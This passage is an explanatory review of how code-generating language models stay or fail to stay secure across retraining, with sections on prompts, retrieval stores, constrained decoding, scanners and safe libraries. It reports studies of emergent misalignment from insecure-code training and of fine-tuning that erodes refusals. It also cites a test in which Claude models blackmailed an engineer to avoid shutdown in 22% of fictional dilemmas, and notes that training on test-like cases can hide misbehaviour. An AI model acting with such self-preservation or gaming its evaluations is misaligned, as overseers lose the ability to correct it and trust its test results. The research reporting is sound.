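The models always picked the most probable token, so these losses don't come from random variation between attempts. However, Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and leaving it on might have prevented some of its mistakes.

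Sheng and Lu also tested whether the old version's confidence in its solutions could predict which tasks the new version would lose. On HumanEval, it did not predict these losses well. Across their results, it ranked a lost task as riskier than a retained one 44% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same program helped more often on code, but no measure worked for every update. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but this produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model failed some tasks the new one would have solved.

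Older studies found the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports regression rates above 60% in some updates, with more regressions when the overall improvement was small. Some of its tests scored summaries on a continuous scale, which is sensitive to small changes, so not every regression was a serious failure. *FlipGuard* (2024) studies regressions caused by preference optimisation. It distinguishes these losses, which occur on the same task, from the familiar problem of a model forgetting one task while learning another.

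Security flaws can also return while the average improves, as eval injection did in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers therefore need to recheck each earlier fix after retraining instead of relying on the new average.

### Later training that undoes earlier training

A security repair also has to survive later training, which safety training often fails to do. Domingues and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes with only a small amount of harmless data. Rao and colleagues describe work suggesting that tuned models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that larger models do so more strongly. If that applies to code, a repaired model would tend to drift back towards writing insecure code, because it learned the insecure patterns in pretraining.

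The same weakness can help developers, since later training can also undo harmful changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's persona explanation, reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model.

Such a recovery may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the questions asked for answers in code format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of these misaligned answers.

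Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice to test whether models recover quickly. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples, and it resisted a second round of risky advice. But this apparent repair came largely from a superficial difference between the two sets of examples, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

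In secure-code training, later stages have reversed some earlier gains. During DiSCo's preference stage, Mistral lost most of its improvement on ordinary programming problems. In Quan and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning without token rewards slightly reduced the security gained from fine-tuning.

In both cases the later stage was also meant to improve security. A harder test would be to give a model security training, continue with months of ordinary training on new programming tasks, and then measure the old flaws again. Without such a test, the claim that security repairs wear off rests mainly on research into other behaviours.

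### Effects that developers can predict

Many results of fine-tuning are regular enough to predict. SafeCoder and localized preference optimisation, for instance, each improved the security of every model in their developers' main tests. Even in the experiments that mixed insecure code with conversations, the average rate of misaligned answers in code format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, although some individual questions produced unexpected results.

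Developers can also control some side effects through the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared in open models by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide copies of the model from partway through training, so for GPT-4o they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

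Stopping early worked less well when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on questions about harm and safety, and the researchers couldn't prevent this by stopping early while keeping 90% of the trained skill. Side effects closely related to the trained task may therefore be the hardest to avoid. In a security repair, one such effect could be a change in how the model writes the surrounding code.

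Some researchers have tried to predict side effects before training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that activations from the original model also helped predict how rewording a prompt would change the misalignment. This method also needs some scores from the misaligned model, so it can't replace testing. The paper also found that removing a direction associated with misalignment could reduce misalignment in one model but increase it in another trained on different data.

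The best evidence that training can spread in a useful way comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and tested it on three such dilemmas:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
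|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, but more of them | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last set, the model gives advice rather than choosing how to act, so the examples differ considerably from the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas, by contrast, did not reduce misbehaviour on checks it hadn't targeted.

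Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The resulting gains survived later reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the different methods added up. But the later training also aimed to prevent harm, so it was an easier test of whether the gains last than training for an unrelated purpose.

The experiments concern ethical conduct, so applying them to code security is an inference. Their results resemble SecPI's advantage over SafeCoder on unseen weaknesses. In both fields, training on examples that included the reasons for a choice generalized better than training on examples of the choice alone.

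Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases that resemble a test makes the test less useful, because the training hides a problem without removing much of it. A developer who retrained a code generator on a security benchmark's tasks would run the same risk. The pass rate would rise, but it would no longer reliably indicate how securely the model writes other programs.

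## Blocking unsafe output and keeping fixes outside the model

If retraining is hard to control, developers may prefer to keep their fixes outside the model. They can put a repair in at least four places: the instructions the model receives, the software that picks its next token, a scanner that checks the finished code, or a library that the code calls. The first three are forms of output suppression, which means preventing a model from producing or delivering unsafe code without changing its weights. A repair accumulates in any of these places if the next program benefits from it without anyone repeating the work. Gonze's argument excludes this possibility, because its second step is that retraining is the only way to accumulate repairs to standard patterns.

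### Security instructions

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code. Kabanov found that this helped only a little, and Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, found much the same with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the models 250 harmless Python tasks and asked for secure production code, but Semgrep still found a weakness in 23% of the programs on average. More than 13% of the programs that passed their functional tests were vulnerable.

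These plain instructions were fairly weak, however. One reminds the model that it is writing production code and should turn off debugging output. The other adds that a static analyser will check the code, so it should be secure. Neither makes the model list possible attacks before writing code, a step that helped much more in Kabanov's study.

SecureForge replaces them with a longer system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, and builds it from the target model's mistakes. A language model first writes ordinary coding tasks for each weakness on MITRE's Top 25 list, without mentioning attacks. SecureForge then keeps the tasks for which the target model writes code that Semgrep flags.

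Next, a language model rewords each task again and again. The software estimates how often each new wording leads to a flaw, and uses that to decide whether to continue from it:

chance of accepting the new task = its flaw rate ÷ flaw rate of the current task

If the current task leads to a flaw 40% of the time and the new one 20%, the software accepts the new one half the time. It always accepts a task with a higher flaw rate. This makes the collection more varied without drifting towards tasks that the model already handles safely. In the last step, GPT-5.4 reads the flawed programs and Semgrep's reports, then revises the system prompt. The software tests the revisions and builds on the best ones.

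On 250 new tasks, the optimised prompts reduced the share of vulnerable programs by up to 48%, depending on the model, and hardly changed the share that passed functional tests. On 203 tasks taken from real sessions with coding agents, the prompts improved the rate of programs that passed both checks by up to 13.5%. Code injection and missing authentication were exceptions. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not capture.

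Semgrep both guided the search and graded the result. Lunghi and colleagues compared analyser results with independent tests and found that this arrangement overstated the gains, so the 48% may also be too high. The experiment also covers only Python and only requests that a model answers in one go.

A prompt optimised for one model may not work for another, so a developer who changes models may have to run the search again. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost at $150, but they also give a volume of 50 million tokens and a price of $15 per million, which comes to $750. Either sum is small for a company. Training SecPI cost less, under $100, but prompt optimisation also works with closed models.

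### A store of repaired code

A prompt can include an example of a repair instead of general advice. *SecCoder* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that comes close to contradicting Gonze's premise. When someone fixes a flaw, the repaired program goes into a store of secure code. For each new request, a second model converts the request and every stored program into lists of numbers. The software then picks the program whose list is most similar to the request's and adds it to the prompt as an example.

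In the paper's example, a programmer asks for a function that reads one entry of an array. On its own, the model writes code that checks whether the index is too large but not whether it is negative. The software retrieves a program about disk drives that checks both ends of a range, and with that program in the prompt, the model writes code that checks both ends too.

SecCoder raised the security pass rates of five small models by an average of 12 percentage points. CodeGen-350M, the smallest model, gained the most, rising from 58.2% to 75.3%, while InCoder gained the least, rising from 69.1% to 73.1%. Scores on HumanEval stayed almost the same, but nobody tested whether the secure programs worked.

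With CodeGen-2.7B, using a random secure program as the example left the pass rate about where it was, at 58.8%, while using SecCoder's choice raised it to 72.8%. Even so, SecCoder often picked a program about a different weakness. On average, it would have had to retrieve about five programs to include one about the right weakness, so a better search might raise the pass rate further.

Zhang and colleagues also report that SecCoder beat SVEN on weaknesses missing from SVEN's training data. The comparison is unfair because they removed those weaknesses from SVEN's data but kept them in SecCoder's store. But it resembles a common situation where a new kind of flaw turns up after training has ended. Developers can add a fix to a store the same day instead of waiting for the model's next round of training.

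The experiment used a fixed store of 596 programs, so it doesn't show how well the method works after years of additions. Prompts also have limited room, and Zhang and colleagues retrieved only one example at a time. With CodeGen-6.1B, the gain was 6 points in C and C++ and 15 in Python.

Someone also has to decide which programs belong in the store, and scanners are unreliable for this. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people review 1,080 generated programs and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep's results matched the human reviews for 65% of the programs and CodeQL's for 61%. Labeling every program secure would have done as well as CodeQL. They propose storing experts' feedback and retrieving it for later requests, which would make the repairs more reliable but require continuing work from experts.

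### Blocking tokens during generation

A model can ignore advice in a prompt. Constrained decoding gives it less choice, because software removes any next token that would break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the others:

new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of the allowed tokens

Commercial and open tools already use constrained decoding widely to produce structured output, according to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025). For code, the rules usually concern grammar or data types. As *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes, the software samples a token, checks whether the program so far can still become valid, and samples again if it can't.

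In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied constrained decoding to security. Their test set, CodeGuard+, has 91 short tasks covering 34 weaknesses. For each task, they specified strings that the program must or must not contain. A program that reads a YAML file, for example, must contain `yaml.safe_load` and not `yaml.load`. For SQL injection, they forbade the usual ways of pasting a variable into text, such as ` + name` and ` % name`.

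Suppose the model is writing the shop's query and has reached this point:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '"
```

The model gives ` +` a probability of 0.7, a comma 0.2 and a closing bracket 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The software blocks ` +` because it would lead to ` + name`, and the comma's probability rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67. But the block comes after the model has written an opening apostrophe in the query for the pasted name, so a comma here produces a command that the database rejects.

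Fu and colleagues deal with this by keeping 25 partial programs at once. One of them may contain `?` instead of the apostrophe, and it can continue as a parameterised query without breaking any rule. For required strings, the software adds the next piece of the string to some of the partial programs and keeps a few of these after each round.

The table compares ordinary sampling with 25 parallel programs, with and without the security rules:

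| Model | Secure and functional: ordinary | Secure and functional: parallel | Secure and functional: parallel with rules | Functional: parallel | Functional: parallel with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 26.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 46.1% | 59.6% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 46.5% | 49.9% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 44.5% | 49.0% | 60.9% | 81.7% | 69.8% |

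With the rules, all four models more often wrote code that was both secure and working, although three of them wrote working code less often. For CodeLlama-34B, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 60% to 87%. By comparison, SVEN's trained prefix raised the share of CodeGen's programs that were both secure and working by only 3 percentage points with ordinary sampling.

These results depend on a person who knew which weakness each task was likely to provoke and wrote rules for it. A coding tool would have to work out the likely weakness from the request. Fu and colleagues also let the software generate up to 100 programs per task to get ten that satisfied the rules, and they scored only those. The method needs control over how the model picks its tokens, so users of a closed model can't apply it unless the provider offers that control.

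The method suits SQL injection because a short pattern in a single line usually distinguishes the flawed query from the repaired one. Even so, the forbidden strings don't cover f-strings, another way of inserting a variable into text in Python, or ` + str(name)`. They would also block harmless code in the same program, such as a greeting that joins "Hello" and the visitor's name.

Log injection has no such pattern. In the failed-login program, the line `logging.warning(message)` is the same whether or not the message is safe, so blocking it would block safe logging too. Passing the username as a separate argument, which prevents SQL injection, doesn't help because the logging library still writes any line break in it. The software could require the string `repr(`, but the model might then apply it to the wrong value or only after writing to the log.

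Fu and colleagues also point out that the software can't determine whether a partial program is unsafe, because a program that hasn't yet neutralised a visitor's text may still do so later. They tried a second method, MuCoLa, which revises all the tokens of a program together and can therefore apply rules to the whole program. With StarCoder2-3B, only 46% of the resulting programs worked. Part of the difficulty was that a safety check must be in the right place. For example, a check that memory is available is useless after the program has used the memory.

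Rules that depend on code elsewhere in a program also cause problems outside security. *Generative Compilation* (2026) reports that constrained decoding can lower the quality of the whole program when it enforces such rules, which include some of the memory rules of the language Rust. Developers also have to rebuild much of a language's rule-checking software to handle unfinished programs.

### Warnings during generation

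Lunghi and colleagues tried explaining the problem to the model instead of blocking a token. Their software runs Semgrep after every line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

Using Semgrep this way raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's secure-and-functional rate on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. When the model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own code without an analyser, the rate reached 63.5%, but this used 18 times as many tokens. Semgrep therefore greatly reduced the tokens needed for the improvement, but it may not have found much that the model couldn't find by itself. Neither of the two older Qwen models in the study improved significantly.

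On BaxBench, the same warnings lowered DeepSeek's secure-and-functional rate from 38.9% to 28.6%. The drop came from a Semgrep rule against servers that accept connections on every network address, a setting the tasks required. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, making the servers unreachable, even though the prompt told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such false alarms before the model sees them.

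Checking every line also requires a fast analyser. CodeQL can trace data from a web form to a log, but it is too slow for this, so checks for flaws like log injection have to wait until the program is complete.

### Filtering finished code

A filter checks code before the programmer receives it. GitHub (2023) added an early filter to Copilot, aimed at hardcoded passwords, SQL injection and path injection. It used a language model to imitate a static analyser, which made it fast enough to check unfinished code. Copilot replaced each blocked suggestion with another. The announcement included no error rates.

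Meta's filter, CodeShield, uses fixed rules. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, it covers more than 50 weaknesses in eight languages and works in two stages. A quick pattern search settles about 90% of cases, typically in less than 70 milliseconds, and a more thorough analysis of the rest takes around 300 milliseconds. Meta released CodeShield with its Llama 3 models, then included it in LlamaFirewall, a free set of safeguards for AI systems, in April 2025 (The Hacker News, *Meta launches LlamaFirewall framework*, 2025). Meta also uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

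For an earlier detector of the same kind, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, based on 50 hand-labelled programs per language. (*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the same two figures for CodeShield.) Suppose a filter with these error rates checks 1,000 programs, 400 of them insecure:

insecure programs stopped = 0.79 × 400 = 316

all programs stopped = 316 ÷ 0.96 = 329

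The filter lets 84 insecure programs through and stops 13 of the 600 secure ones. Of the 671 programs that reach programmers, about one in eight is still insecure.

These error rates don't carry over to other code. The next table makes the same calculation with the precision and recall that Lunghi and colleagues measured for Bandit and Semgrep on DeepSeek's working programs:

| Per 1,000 programs | Insecure | Insecure but let through | Secure but stopped |
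|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's detector (insecure share assumed) | 400 | 84 | 13 of 600 |
| SecEvalPlus | 620 | 594 | 9 of 380 |
| BaxBench | 410 | 277 | 211 of 590 |
| RiskyPy | 455 | 28 | 470 of 545 |

The filter would do almost nothing on SecEvalPlus, and on RiskyPy it would block most of the good code. Meta's figures look much better partly because the labelled programs came from Meta's own benchmark, which may suit the detector's rules. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 100 of the 1,000 programs were insecure and the detector wrongly blocked secure code at the same rate as before, its precision would fall from 96% to 80%.

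Some correct alerts concern flaws that nobody can exploit. Aitel and Geer call a flaw in the code a hazard, and call it a risk only if an attacker can use it. A dangerous function in a web server, for example, is a hazard but not a risk if no outside data ever reaches it. A scanner that matches patterns, which they call a "pointing machine", can only identify hazards. They think that language models could identify risks better, because the models can analyze how a program will run and what an attacker might try.

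### Scanning and repair in current tools

GitHub's announcement *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes three automatic security checks on the agent's finished work. CodeQL scans the new code, a second tool looks for passwords and keys, and a third compares newly added libraries with a database of known vulnerabilities. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before handing over the work.

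In June 2026, GitHub extended these checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, when they work in GitHub projects (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The checks are free for Copilot's agent and on by default. A project's administrators can switch them off, for instance if CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

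GitHub also offers a tool for repairing flaws already in a project. As *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) explains, a programmer assigns an alert to Copilot, which reads the relevant files, proposes a fix and runs CodeQL again. If the alert remains, Copilot revises the fix. The process usually takes two to four minutes and ends with a draft for a person to review.

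Because CodeQL analyzes the whole project, it can find log injections that token blocking can't prevent. But rescanning with CodeQL after a repair shows only that the alert has gone. Copilot's agent also runs the project's own tests, which offers some protection against repairs that break the program. A repair loop can't fix flaws its scanner doesn't report, and CodeQL missed most of the flaws in Le and colleagues' test.

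CodeQL supports only some languages. Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* reports that GitHub planned to add AI-based detection for scripts and other files that CodeQL doesn't cover.

A detection rule added to a scanner applies to every later scan, whichever model wrote the code, and can also find old flaws. But the model keeps making the same mistake, so the repair loop has to fix it each time. Einstein and colleagues found that optimised prompts reduce this work. They sent Semgrep's reports back to several GPT models and let them try again up to 36 times. A few attempts with the optimised prompts left fewer tasks with flaws than 30 attempts with the plain prompts.

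### Libraries and safe defaults

Gonze's alternative to generated code is maintained libraries, but in *Novel security risks from generated code*, Gonze worries that easy code generation will reduce the need for them. Gonze wants code generators to use libraries and programmers to ask for trustworthy ones. If they do, even Gonze's account implies that fixes can accumulate in the libraries without retraining the model.

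In the failed-login program, for example, a programmer could put `repr` in the shared function instead of in `describe_failure`:

```python
def record(message):
    logging.warning(repr(message))
```

Every function that calls `record` is now safe from log injection, including functions that a model writes later. The fix fails only if new code calls `logging` directly, and a simple pattern-matching scanner can find those calls.

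Experiments support the idea that models write safer code when the library handles security. The best evidence is the YAML comparison by Santos de Moura and colleagues, in which every working program that used a safe-by-default library was secure. However, the two libraries compared were also for different languages.

CodeGuard+ suggests how often a library could help. Fu and colleagues chose the use of a safe library or function as the security rule for 42 of its 91 tasks, covering 17 of the 34 weaknesses.

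Switching libraries is also one of the easier repairs for a model to make. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, replacing Python's standard XML reader with a hardened version was the only repair that helped more than one of the three models. Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 of 99 cases this way and broke 6 programs. Removing `eval`, which runs text as code, usually means rewriting the surrounding code. The same model solved 2 of 63 `eval` cases and broke 23 programs.

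Some web frameworks protect against cross-site scripting by escaping text, which means neutralising characters that a browser could read as code. Jinja2, a Python library for building web pages, doesn't escape text unless the programmer turns the feature on, so Fu and colleagues had to require the word `autoescape` in one of their tasks. A framework that escapes text by default makes that step unnecessary. These studies don't measure how much such a default reduces cross-site scripting in generated code.

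A safe default in a shared function or framework can also prevent a whole class of flaws at once. Aitel and Geer argue that the value of fixing a single flaw depends on how many there are. Removing one of six is a real improvement, but removing one of 6,000 makes no difference. If generated code contains thousands of copies of the same flaw, correcting them one by one therefore achieves little.

Libraries also have drawbacks. Someone has to maintain them, projects have to install the updates, and a flaw in a popular library affects every program that uses it. The model also has to use the right library, and it may default to an older one.

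A shared instruction file can help with that choice. It is a text file in the project that a coding agent reads before each task, and it can list the libraries to use and the functions to avoid. The team can add a line whenever it finds a recurring flaw, and everyone on the project benefits. The closest evidence for such files is from SecureForge's system prompts, which work similarly but come from thousands of test tasks, so a few hand-written lines may help less. Agents may also disregard the lines, as the models did when Lunghi and colleagues told them to put the task first.

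### Code that bypasses these protections

Each of these layers protects only the code that passes through it. The following table sets out what each one requires and what happens without it:

| Layer | What accumulates | Who maintains it | Main costs | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or instruction file | Advice about past flaws | Toolmaker or project team | Longer prompts, new tests for each model | The model follows its usual habits |
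| Store of secure examples | Repaired programs | Experts who review repairs | Review time, space in the prompt | The model has no repair to copy |
| Blocked and required strings | Rules for short patterns | Security specialists | Writing rules, generating extra programs | Probable but unsafe tokens get through |
| Filter, scanner or repair loop | Detection rules | Scanner's developers | Delays, false alarms, broken programs | Flaws remain until a person notices them |
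| Library with safe defaults | Repairs to shared code | Library's maintainers | Updates, reliance on outside code | Every program needs its own repair |

Einstein and colleagues scanned real projects before and after 203 tasks that people had carried out with coding agents. In 22 tasks, the changes introduced at least one weakness that Semgrep could detect, while only four tasks removed one. These results give a rough idea of how often weaknesses get past ordinary precautions.

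Recurring security flaws are harder to find later if nobody knows where the code came from. Aitel and Geer recommend keeping records of the models, prompts and datasets behind AI-written code, much as companies list the software components in their products. A team that discovered a recurring flaw could then look for other programs that came from the same model. Aitel and Geer also recommend continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits.

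Gonze's premise is too strong, because repairs can accumulate in prompts, stores, scanners and libraries. But someone who pastes a model's script from a chat window into a project may have none of these protections. Retraining the model would help that person too, but only until a new family of models replaces it, while a good library can outlast many models.
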